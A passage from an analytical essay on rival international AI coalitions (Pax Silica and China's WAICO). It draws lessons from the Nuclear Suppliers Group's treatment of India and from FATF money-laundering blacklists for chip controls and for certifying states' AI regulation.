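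A founding declaration with full marks for all five principles would score 3 - 2 = +1 on the index, so it would appear to favour development and sovereignty. WAICO could reach +2.0 even with full marks for safety, if it also had full marks for the three positive principles and none for rights. The score therefore doesn't show that WAICO neglects safety, and China's 2025 action plan does include safety and controllability.

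WAICO's position also looks less unusual in the full table of scores. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state and receives the highest score for development. Its orientation score of +1.0 is only half a point below the Chinese initiative's, so WAICO had an empty space to fill only if half a point is a meaningful difference. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether other people would assign the same scores.

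The study also leaves out Pax Silica, which is a bigger gap. Pax Silica's texts contain little about human rights or safe models, and the San Francisco Declaration opens with the signatories' shared interest in sovereignty. It would probably score near zero or slightly above on the study's index, far from the EU AI Act. If so, it is inaccurate to describe 2026 as a contest between a Western side focused on rights and safety and a Chinese side focused on development, because the United States, the leading Western power, had already moved to a group built on security and growth.

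Guey and colleagues also made three predictions about WAICO, which formed a month after their draft.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's members were expected to come mainly from developing countries with little presence in Western-led bodies, and they did. Ten of the 29 founders listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* are African, and none belongs to the OECD.

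China's World AI Cooperation Organization appears to set no political test for entry. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) summarises the founding agreement, mentioning the UN Charter and the benefit of all humanity but no condition about how a state governs itself. A summary could omit such a condition, so the membership is better evidence. It includes democracies such as Brazil as well as one-party states such as Cuba and Laos. But a rule that admits any sovereign state still excludes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, because Beijing does not recognise it as a state.

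Finally, they expected WAICO and GPAI to share few members. The prediction holds, since only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both.

All three predictions have held so far, but they were fairly safe. Guey and colleagues explain that they based the predictions on reports already circulating about which regions China had invited. The membership would also have been much the same if states had simply followed long-standing ties, even with no interest in WAICO's plans for development.

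### Who chose which group

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. The overlap is small partly because both groups are small. If 25 and 38 countries joined at random from the UN's 193 members, about five would belong to both (25 × 38 ÷ 193 ≈ 4.9), which is only about four more than the one known case.

This is partly because the two groups recruited different kinds of state. Washington looked for countries with chip factories, laboratories, capital or minerals, while Beijing mostly appealed to countries that lacked AI industries. Few states were attractive to both sides. The groups also divide along their members' older ties to the two powers and, less neatly, along BRICS membership. At least seven BRICS members had signed up to WAICO by August, but two others, India and the UAE, had joined Pax Silica.

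Both sides value Kazakhstan for its large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need and its location between Russia and China. In June it became the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica, and the next month it signed the WAICO agreement. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference and praised China's leadership. Kazakhstan was hedging between the two groups, and for a few weeks it seems to have suffered no consequences.

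India made a clearer choice. It joined Pax Silica in February and signed the San Francisco Declaration, and it is not among WAICO's founders. It has both security and economic reasons to favour Pax Silica, since it has a disputed border with China and wants its own chip industry. India may have lost little by not joining WAICO, because Xi's plans for AI centres with partner countries extend to India through groups such as BRICS, according to Financial Express.

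The Gulf states split. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the three monarchies signed in June. The UAE wanted chips so badly that G42, its leading AI company, had designed an assurance framework around Pax Silica's compliance demands. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) presents the country as a trusted partner in AI. Oman joined WAICO instead. Saudi Arabia is not among WAICO's founders or on The National's June list of Pax Silica members.

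Security probably mattered in the Gulf too. The Iran war stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks earlier in 2026, and Helberg publicly praised the UAE's courage. For Qatar and the UAE, Iran is a much closer danger than the United States or China, and Walt would expect them to stay aligned with the power that can protect them. Iran joined WAICO on 31 July. Oman has long mediated between Iran and the United States, so it had less reason to avoid a group that Iran might join.

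Brazil and Indonesia are founding members of WAICO. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, names Brazil alongside Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Brazil also belongs to GPAI, and both Brazil and Indonesia have applied to join the OECD, so it would be a mistake to treat Brazil as having changed sides. Kenya helped to found both WAICO and the international network of safety institutes. Governments appear to find it easy to combine WAICO with Western-led groups that do not require loyalty.

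### The letter about choosing sides

Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed Washington. On 14 August Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads, according to Stanciuc. It calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment and urges countries to choose deliberately, though it never names China. Reuters could not determine when Washington would send the letter or whether officials would change it first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called purportedly leaked documents.

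The effect of such an exclusivity rule depends on how much a member values each group. Suppose Pax Silica is worth 6 to Karsia and WAICO is worth 2. Without the rule, Karsia joins both and gains 8. With the rule, it stays in Pax Silica and WAICO loses a member. But a poorer state might value Pax Silica at 2 and WAICO at 3. It would also join both without the rule, but with the rule it would leave Pax Silica.

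Washington therefore risks losing the members that gain the least from Pax Silica. Many of the letter's intended recipients had signed only a symbolic statement in June and had little to lose by leaving. The United States could strengthen the threat by tying chip licences to the choice, but then a mineral supplier such as Kazakhstan might decide that depending on Washington was too dangerous. China can make counter-offers to the same states.

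The San Francisco Declaration hints at an inner circle. Its ten signatories are exactly the ten states that had joined Pax Silica by February, and none is known to belong to WAICO. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did many later members with no tie to WAICO, so its absence is not evidence of punishment. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

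### Washington and Beijing talk directly

The United States and China have kept their discussions of AI safety outside both groups. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and an emergency channel for warning each other about serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed the channel that month. VOA reports that it was still not working in mid-November and that the two sides relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials.

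The United States and China planned further talks for the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi expected to meet on 19 November. Bessent wanted to discuss how each side could share its methods for testing advanced systems, and other planned talks dealt with misuse. These subjects are closer to AI safety than most of what Pax Silica's members have agreed on. Although China is outside the American coalition, it is one of Washington's main partners in talks on AI safety.

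Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the Commerce Department issued the rule on Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. Beijing answered the declaration mildly. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to exclusive groupings and called AI "a shared asset of humanity", as Tseng reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026). She did not say whether Xi would raise the pact with Trump.

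China could have responded more forcefully, as it did during the tariff war, when it used its near-monopolies in important minerals to retaliate. Perhaps its leaders saw little threat in a non-binding declaration, or perhaps they didn't want to spoil the summit. If they take countermeasures later, the chip rule is the more likely cause, because it can deprive Chinese companies of computing power, which the declaration can't do by itself. But Washington issued both on the same day, so it will be hard to tell which one Beijing is responding to.

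### Which theory fits best

Competitive regime creation best describes China's behaviour. Beijing disliked the rules of clubs such as GPAI and could not change them from inside, so it founded a body with the opposite entry rule. Guey and colleagues use the same idea, but they expect WAICO to serve mainly as a place where developing countries agree on a position before they go to the UN, which is a milder role than writing rival rules. WAICO has no budget or record, so it could still take on either role, or one after the other.

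This theory explains less about why the other 37 states joined. Schweller's concept of bandwagoning for profit explains their decision better, although the profit is small. Xi pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. If all of these went to the other 37 members, each would receive about 27 a year. China's open-weight models are worth more, but any country can download them without joining. States probably joined WAICO because membership required little of them and kept them on good terms with Beijing. The UAE and India could expect larger gains from Pax Silica, in the form of chips, investment and a place in American supply chains.

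Waltz's theory fits less well. WAICO's members have not agreed to pool chips, coordinate export controls or help China if the United States cuts it off. China is building up its own chip industry, which is the internal balancing Waltz would expect, but it has not turned WAICO into an alliance. Russia is the only other great power in the group. Japan, South Korea and India all work with the United States, which fits Levy and Thompson's finding that states tended to work with leading sea powers. But Japan and South Korea were American allies long before Pax Silica, so their membership adds little evidence.

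WAICO would look much more like a balancing coalition if its members jointly restricted the supply of something the United States needs. Indonesia mines more nickel than any other country, Brazil has some of the largest reserves of rare earths, and China refines most of the world's supply. An agreement among them to limit exports to Pax Silica's members would be costly for all three and hard to explain as a plan for development.

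## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

For more than thirty years after testing a nuclear device in 1974, India could buy very little from the world's main nuclear exporters. Few states with enough scientists and money to respond to exclusion have been outside a coalition for so long.

India faced the rules of both the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, accepts almost any state. The NSG is a smaller group of exporters that agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists 48 members.

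Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to share equipment and knowledge. States that had exploded a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) concludes from case studies that offers of nuclear technology were effective in persuading states to join. India refused to join because it would not give up the option of a bomb while China kept one.

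### How India's test created the club

In the 1950s India could choose among nuclear suppliers. Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) describes how Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, played them off against each other. He visited Moscow in 1955 while the Americans were arranging a reactor sale, and Indian officials later told Washington about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. Britain supplied the design for India's first research reactor, and Canada sold it a larger one, CIRUS, which used American heavy water. An American firm helped design a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. India used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its 1974 test, which it called a peaceful explosion.

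Seven suppliers began meeting in London the next year. They chose each other for what they could export, so the group included both the United States and the Soviet Union, as well as France, which had refused to sign the NPT. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*, the American secretary of state promised the French that the group would decide everything by consensus. India's conduct had prompted the suppliers to form the group, but they did not require each other to align with Washington or to join the NPT, which India had also rejected.

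The first guidelines were fairly mild. Members agreed to show restraint in selling plants for reprocessing or for enriching uranium, the two ways of making bomb material, and to require safeguards on what they sold. Canada also wanted to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it built itself, but France opposed this. India could therefore still buy from some suppliers. When the United States stopped sending fuel to the Tarapur power station, which American firms had built, France supplied it instead.

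After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. In 1992 the NSG's members agreed to require full-scope safeguards for new sales to any state that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not recognise as a nuclear power. India could have met this condition only by opening its weapons sites to inspectors and effectively disarming. The rule was based on conduct and applied equally to Israel and Pakistan, which had closer ties to Washington than India did. But France, which joined the treaty that same year, could keep its weapons and still buy from NSG members without full-scope safeguards, because it had first tested a weapon in 1960, before the treaty's cut-off date.

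### What India did without the suppliers

India built its own nuclear industry. When Canada withdrew, Indian engineers finished a partly built Canadian reactor in Rajasthan and then built more of the same type. Bhabha had wanted a self-sufficient programme since the 1950s, so exclusion probably sped up this effort more than it inspired it.

The restrictions hurt India mostly by limiting its electricity generation. In the 1980s Indian planners aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but in 2008 the country had only about 4,100, and a shortage of uranium kept many of its reactors well below full power. Funding and management problems also contributed to the shortfall. The restrictions did less to stop the weapons programme, which needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, and India tested five more devices in 1998.

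Indian leaders called the regime discriminatory. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, described it as "nuclear apartheid". A decade later, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) still called for "non-discriminatory" disarmament. Yet India did not retaliate by selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to other excluded states. It gave up some potential customers, and its restraint later became its best argument for an exemption.

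### The 2008 waiver

In 2005 the United States offered India civil nuclear trade, which required the NSG to make an exception. The members failed to agree on one in August 2008, according to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland were the main objectors. Two weeks later, after heavy American lobbying, the members approved a revised text by consensus.

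The waiver let members sell to India's civil nuclear programme without full-scope safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver* (2008) lists the Indian commitments on which it was based. India would separate its civil and military facilities, accept safeguards on the civil ones, follow the group's export rules, refrain from spreading enrichment and reprocessing technology, and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors on the civil list and kept the other eight closed to inspectors.

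The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, argued that the decision violated the NPT and condemned the pressure on the six objectors. Critics also worried that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. Supporters replied that inspectors would see more of India's nuclear industry than before, and that decades of denying India nuclear trade had not made it disarm.

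India's conduct and its alignment with the United States both contributed to its 2008 exception. India had stopped testing in 1998 and had a good record on exports, so its behaviour alone doesn't explain why the exception came in 2008. By then Washington wanted India as a partner to offset China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. Good relations with Washington were not enough either. Pakistan, a formal American ally, asked for a similar deal and didn't get one, largely because of its record of nuclear sales. Israel proposed criteria in 2007 that would have let it trade, but the group did not adopt them.

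China, an NSG member since 2004, could have blocked the waiver but did not. It has more firmly opposed India's membership, which would give India a veto. Beijing insists that members should belong to the NPT, but Gheorghe reports that it favours admitting Pakistan, which has not signed the treaty either. Between 2016 and 2018, India joined the other three main export-control groups, which cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological weapons. China belongs to none of them, so it could not keep India out. This suggests that India's rivalry with China now matters more than India's conduct, although India's refusal to sign the NPT is a more natural reason to object in a nuclear group.

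### Resistance from other outsiders

Most states outside the NSG had signed the treaty, so their complaint differed from India's. They had given up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful technology, and then a group of suppliers meeting in private decided not to sell them some of it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has argued at treaty conferences for decades that such restrictions violate Article IV. The suppliers reply that the treaty also forbids helping anyone to build a bomb, and that it does not oblige any state to sell a particular machine.

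The complaints had some effect. At a 1995 conference, the treaty's members called for more openness about export controls, and the NSG held public seminars on its work. But exclusion alone did not give states a common interest. The same conference endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, as the NSG notes in its own history. Treaty members without weapons already accepted such safeguards, so they had no reason to want India, which had promised less, to buy on easier terms.

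Some states outside the NSG traded with each other. In the 1990s China, which had not yet joined, sold India fuel for Tarapur even though the two were rivals. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, ran the most damaging trade. He had worked in the Netherlands and took home designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He bought parts through a network of foreign firms. When Pakistan moved to a faster centrifuge, he began to export surplus parts for the old one through many of the same channels, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He sold to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

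Ellis (2001) argues in *Beyond Nonproliferation* that the usual controls hardly affect secondary suppliers of this kind, though they may slow a weapons programme, raise its cost or attach a stigma to it. Khan's business supports this up to a point, since a supply ban had helped to create a seller whom the suppliers could not discipline. But Khan charged high prices, and Libya had barely begun to run its centrifuges when it gave up the programme in 2003.

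China's reactor sales to Pakistan were a more open challenge. China agreed to build the first reactor in 1991 and continued after it joined the NSG, whose rules forbid new sales of this kind. China said its earlier agreements covered the later reactors, but other members doubted this. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so they are a less direct danger than centrifuges. India's waiver gave Beijing a useful precedent but cannot have caused sales that began seventeen years earlier. The NSG did not penalize China, since it decides by consensus and can hardly punish a great power that is a member.

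### Did supply controls slow weapons programmes?

An export control can matter even if it fails to stop a weapons programme. Koch's *Frustration and Delay* (2019) calls its other results secondary effects. A government that cannot buy a plant may take years to build one, and in that time its leaders may change or a rival may offer it a settlement.

Gheorghe has the most extensive data. She used interviews and documents from twenty archives to identify the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants between 1939 and 2014. She argues that buyers get bomb technology most easily when many suppliers compete, and that great powers can restrain this competition only when their own rivalry is mild.

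| Period | Great-power relations | New nuclear-armed states | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Intense rivalry between two superpowers | 7 | About one every 4 years |
| 1975–1990 | Milder rivalry; the NSG begins | 2 | One every 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | The United States dominant; a stricter NSG | 1, while South Africa disarmed | One in 24 years |

Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975. The trend fits her theory, but the first row exaggerates the contrast because it includes the United States and Britain, which are not among the countries whose programmes she thinks the nuclear market helped.

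Early (2020), reviewing the study, suggests two other explanations for the decline. It may reflect the growing number of treaties and rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever the balance of power. These include nuclear-weapon-free zones and a 2004 UN resolution that made it harder for governments to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test what was unsafe to sell. Early thinks the best test is still to come, because Gheorghe predicts that nuclear weapons will spread faster as China and Russia challenge American dominance, while Early's explanations do not.

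Her case studies show more about how the controls worked. In the mid-1970s South Korea and Pakistan had both arranged to buy reprocessing plants from France, and the United States pressed France to cancel both sales. Canada threatened to withhold reactors from South Korea, and the United States threatened to stop funding those it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and ended its effort by 1981. Pakistan turned to Khan's centrifuges and had a bomb within about a decade. The outcomes differed because South Korea depended on American troops and loans, while Pakistan was more frightened, having just seen its main enemy test a nuclear device.

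Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is more sceptical of supply controls. He argues that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge, a design from the 1960s, without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. If he is right, most states lack the bomb because they don't want it. Libya is a problem for this view, because it made little progress even with parts and designs from Khan. Still, Libya was unusually short of engineers, and North Korea, though poor, made the plutonium for its first test in a reactor it had built itself. On the whole, the controls seem to have delayed weak or dependent states considerably, but they delayed determined, capable states much less.

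### Why no rival suppliers' group formed

The Soviet Union, the obvious leader for a rival group, was instead a founding member of the NSG. It had its own reasons to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, especially to West Germany. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work an ISSF review discusses, argue that the superpowers "colluded" to keep others from acquiring them. Those who prefer an inclusive AI regime to a club of democracies can cite this precedent.

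The NSG also admitted the states most able to compete with it. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil joined in the 1990s and China in 2004. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Libya and North Korea remained outside and had some ability to sell sensitive technology, but several of them were bitter enemies. Gheorghe also finds that few buyers dared to deal with them, because their customers risked American sanctions. The non-aligned states were far more numerous and had votes, but they had no reactors to sell, so a new club would have given them nothing to buy. They could already make their case at the IAEA and at treaty conferences.

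An AI coalition that excludes China would resemble an NSG formed in 1975 without the Soviet Union, which could then have equipped every state the Western suppliers refused. China can already supply other outsiders with chips and models, even if the chips are worse.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* models its Secure Chips Agreement on the NPT and argues that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods, because fewer companies make them. The comparison is much weaker for algorithms and for model weights, the numbers that a trained AI system runs on.

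| | Nuclear equipment | Advanced AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can supply it | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item under the NSG | 1 to 3 companies at many stages of production | A few developers for the best models; anyone, once a model is public | Any researcher who knows the method |
| What copying takes | Years of industrial work | Years of industrial work | Access to the file | An explanation and some skill |
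| What an inspector can count | Facilities and nuclear material | Chips and data centres | Very little | Almost nothing |

Chips have other features that suit a suppliers' club. In 2024 fewer than one in 400,000 chips was advanced, so controls could exempt ordinary electronics. A verifier could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. A late reply would suggest that somebody had moved the chip.

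But knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for. India could divide its reactors into civil and military lists because inspectors can measure the fuel that enters and leaves each one. A data centre can switch between civil and military work without leaving that kind of trace, so inspectors would need a way to check the computations themselves.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability also falls as algorithms improve, whereas a bomb still takes several kilograms of plutonium, not much less than in 1945. If the number of operations needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. A state with a fixed stock of older chips would eventually be able to train it. Chip controls could keep that state behind the leaders, but they could not permanently stop it from reaching a given level of dangerous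 ability.

A model's weights would be even harder to withhold. After Khan took the centrifuge designs, Pakistan spent years finding parts and making the machines work. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it the same day on suitable hardware and send copies to others. Limits on chips would restrict how many copies a thief could run at once. That matters if the danger comes from large numbers of AI agents, but much less if one copy can help design a pathogen.

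*Domestic frontier AI regulation* concedes that critics may also see a chip agreement, like the NPT, as unfairly dividing states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. A defender of the agreement could answer that a state can still qualify by regulating its developers, whereas India could not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT because it had not tested a bomb before 1967. That answer would be less convincing if the members kept the right to train the most powerful systems for themselves.

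## Money-laundering blacklists

Between 2000 and 2006, every state on the first blacklist of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) came off it, most by changing their laws, and none founded a rival body. FATF asked for much less than the nuclear suppliers asked of India. An offshore banking centre could comply by passing some laws and hiring people to enforce them.

The G7 created FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. FATF's members issued forty recommendations the next year and added rules against terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. None of these standards is legally binding. The American think tank CNAS (2022) describes FATF as a 65-person body in Paris at the top of a system that operates mostly inside private banks and other financial firms.

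### How banks enforce the lists

In a talk on her book about the blacklists, Julia Morse explained why banks use them. Governments require banks to identify their customers and examine risky ones more closely, and regulators fine the banks that don't. These fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. Banks often treat a customer's country as a sign of risk, and they use FATF's list to judge which countries are risky.

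A bank might then delay payments from a listed country, charge more for them or stop doing business there, without any government ordering it to. Banks in the listed country lose money, so they press their government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle the earnings migrants send home also lobbied for reform.

FATF's members currently call for direct financial countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. Most listed countries are on the milder "grey list", which is for governments that have promised to fix specific faults by agreed dates.

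### The first blacklist

In 2000 and 2001, FATF reviewed 47 countries and territories against 25 criteria, such as whether banks allowed anonymous accounts and whether secrecy laws obstructed foreign investigators. It declared 23 of them non-cooperative, 15 in 2000 and eight in 2001. According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, each government could comment on a draft report and discuss it face to face before the members adopted it.

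The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama tightened their rules and came off the blacklist within a year. Russia passed a money-laundering law in 2001, came off in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. Nauru, a Pacific island that had licensed hundreds of banks with no real offices, abolished them and came off in 2005. The United States had also imposed separate penalties on Nauru, so the blacklist alone doesn't explain the change.

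Burma was the last to leave the FATF blacklist, in October 2006. VOA's *Burma Removed From List of Money-Laundering Nations* notes that the European Union had called Burma's efforts insufficient earlier that year, so the members' standard for removal may not have been very demanding. FATF had stopped adding new places to the list after 2001, partly because the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank wanted a more cooperative method before they would help with reviews.

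### Did the later lists change laws?

In 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise terrorist financing, but by 2009 only about 20 countries had laws that Morse (2019) counts as strong. About six years later, more than 100 did. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse argues that a new system of lists, which FATF started in 2010, caused much of this change by leading banks to move money away from listed states.

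Morse compares the countries that FATF listed with those it did not. In the figures she gives from her book, almost every listed country had adopted a strong law after five years, compared with about 25 percent of unlisted countries. She also says that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. The two figures are compatible if "eight times" describes the rate of adoption. If about 75 percent of unlisted countries still had no strong law after five years, adoption at eight times their rate would leave 0.75⁸, or about 10 percent, of listed countries without one.

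FATF did not choose the countries at random. None of the countries it later listed had a strong law in 2009, while about 20 percent of the others did, so the listed countries had further to go. FATF also gave them specific demands, which might have prompted some to act even without pressure from banks. But the countries that depended most on cross-border banking complied fastest, as one would expect if pressure from banks was the reason. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower than many listed countries.

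The evidence that banks punished listed countries is weaker. Morse's article used data for 2010 to 2015 and found that cross-border bank lending fell by about 14 percent after a listing. Case Ruchala and Nance (2021) question this result in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*. In a later version of their work, they note that gaps in the data had reduced Morse's sample to ten countries. When they used 47 listed countries and 88 others, the fall shrank to less than 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

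They then tried a method better suited to countries that join a list at different times. The quarterly data showed a fall of about 9 percent, but the margin of error ran from a 35 percent fall to a 26 percent rise. This doesn't rule out Morse's 14 percent, which is well inside that range. The yearly data pointed to a rise. Records of payment messages between banks suggest that newly greylisted countries receive up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) finds economic harm mainly between 2008 and 2015, so the lists may have hurt more in their early years.

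Case Ruchala and Nance also interviewed people who help banks check their customers. Banks consult dozens or hundreds of lists, and they buy detailed information about individual clients, which is more useful to them than a country's rating. The researchers conclude that governments comply because they believe a listing will be costly, whether or not it is. If so, Morse could be right that listings lead governments to change their laws but wrong about how banks respond. FATF would also be a poor guide to how states react to serious harm, because its lists may have done little harm to most of the countries on them.

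### Why so few states resisted

Most governments could meet FATF's demands without giving up much. But small states were willing to organise against a list when it threatened their livelihood. In June 2000, the month of FATF's first blacklist, the OECD named 35 tax havens and pressed them to change rules that brought in much of their business. Barbados and other offshore centres formed a group to contest the OECD's campaign, and the United States withdrew its support for much of the campaign the next year.

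Governments also knew how to get off FATF's lists. FATF publishes the faults each greylisted country must correct, and several early removals showed that members would delist countries that corrected them. This avoids the problem, raised in Davis's work on discriminatory clubs, of outsiders expecting rejection whatever they do.

Nine regional bodies gave most countries outside FATF a place in the system. Members of these bodies review each other against FATF's standards, so a Caribbean government may face assessors from neighbouring islands as well as from Washington. These countries had little say over the standards. Morse calls the system very unequal and says that creating the regional bodies involved some pressure.

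FATF also let in most of the states that could have led opposition to it, including China in 2007 and India in 2010. The rest had few alternatives, since much of world trade is paid for in dollars through American banks. This gave FATF's members something close to Gruber's go-it-alone power.

### Compliance on paper and harm to poor countries

Laws against money laundering are easier to pass than to enforce. Nershi (2024) reports in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96 percent of states meet or largely meet the requirement to criminalise money laundering. But a leak from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, many banks failed to screen suspicious customers properly, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst.

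FATF now also rates how well countries' laws work, though governments don't agree on how to measure this, and nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse finds fewer of them after countries adopt comprehensive laws against terrorist financing. She warns, however, that governments worried about terrorism may be taking other measures at the same time, which could also explain the drop.

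Poor countries find the standards harder to meet. *Predictors for compliance with anti-terrorist financing standards* finds that income per person is the best predictor of compliance across 196 countries. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts only three places from the Global North on a 2025 list: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Standards meant to judge a country's conduct can therefore end up measuring its wealth, even if nobody designed them that way.

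The banks' response can also be out of proportion to the danger. Suppose a bank earns $50,000 a year from business with a small island and would have to spend $60,000 on extra checks. It will leave, even if it suspects nobody there of a crime. Morse says that Caribbean countries which once had four or five international banks now often have one, and that Vanuatu and Nauru for a time had none willing to serve them. Bank capital rules and other costs also contributed. Morse's *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (2020) links the stricter international banking rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis to less trade finance in weaker economies and lower exports.

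FATF has urged banks to judge clients individually, but it cannot order them to resume business they have dropped. A coalition that relies on private companies to punish outsiders may likewise be unable to fully reverse the punishment once an outsider has complied.

### Iran, North Korea and Russia

The states that held out had more to lose by complying, or less to gain. Iran promised reforms in 2016, and FATF's members suspended their call for countermeasures. They restored it in 2020 because Iran had not ratified two treaties on crime and terrorist financing. Iranian opponents of the treaties feared that greater openness would expose how the country evaded sanctions and supported groups such as Hezbollah. Iran could also expect little reward for complying, because American sanctions would still have kept most large banks away. North Korea, which earns money from smuggling and cybercrime,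 has even less reason to disclose its finances.

FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had started its own network for payment messages in 2014, when Western governments discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT, the system most banks use. In 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect several large Russian banks. Russia then moved more of its trade into roubles and Chinese yuan. Sanctions explain these changes better than the FATF suspension, which came later and did not block any payments.

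Russia also remained in the Eurasian regional body and did not renounce FATF's standards. Ukraine asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but the members had not agreed by the end of 2025. Russia reportedly threatened India's defence and energy deals to stay off the lists. If so, that would be a wedge strategy and a good reason to doubt that FATF could treat a great power as it treated Nauru.

### Certifying a country's AI rules

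*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI outside military and intelligence work. An International AI Organization would certify states instead of individual companies, checking whether each state regulates its developers to an agreed minimum standard. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have less chance to learn company secrets. States with few officials could ask the organization to monitor firms for them.

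Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Similarly, the US aviation regulator can already ban another country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls below international standards.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Each member would normally prefer that others bear the burden of punishing an outsider. Under this rule, a state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate.

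Suppose Karsia, the invented monarchy, sells goods worth 20 to certified states and 5 to an uncertified neighbour. It will stop selling to the neighbour to protect its sales to certified states. If the amounts were reversed, it would give up its certificate instead. The rule therefore works only if certified states are most countries' main customers, much as climate clubs must be large to withstand retaliation.

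Trager and colleagues think a small group might have to start the scheme, but they would give seats on the board to states without frontier AI. Karsia could also qualify without becoming a democracy. Ho and colleagues also take FATF as a model, but they list incentives to take part as an unsolved problem.

Import bans would be harder to apply to AI than to airlines. A customs officer can see where a plane comes from, but can't see whether an uncertified model helped to design a car part. Trager and colleagues describe how auditors trace timber from the forest to the shop, and point out that digital files can carry marks of origin. But an exporter who had used an uncertified model would have good reason to remove those marks. The certifier might also have to refuse to certify the United States or China, and its members would then have to block a large share of their imports.

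Certificates could also reward states that comply only on paper. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades states' rules for AI agents in tiers. A state can reach Tier B by having policies specific to agents, while Tier A also requires regulatory action. A certifier that required only Tier B would repeat FATF's early mistake.

### Who would play the part of the banks?

FATF can rely on banks because most large cross-border payments pass through them, regulators can fine them, and they usually lose little by turning away business from a small country. AI has several partial equivalents to banks.

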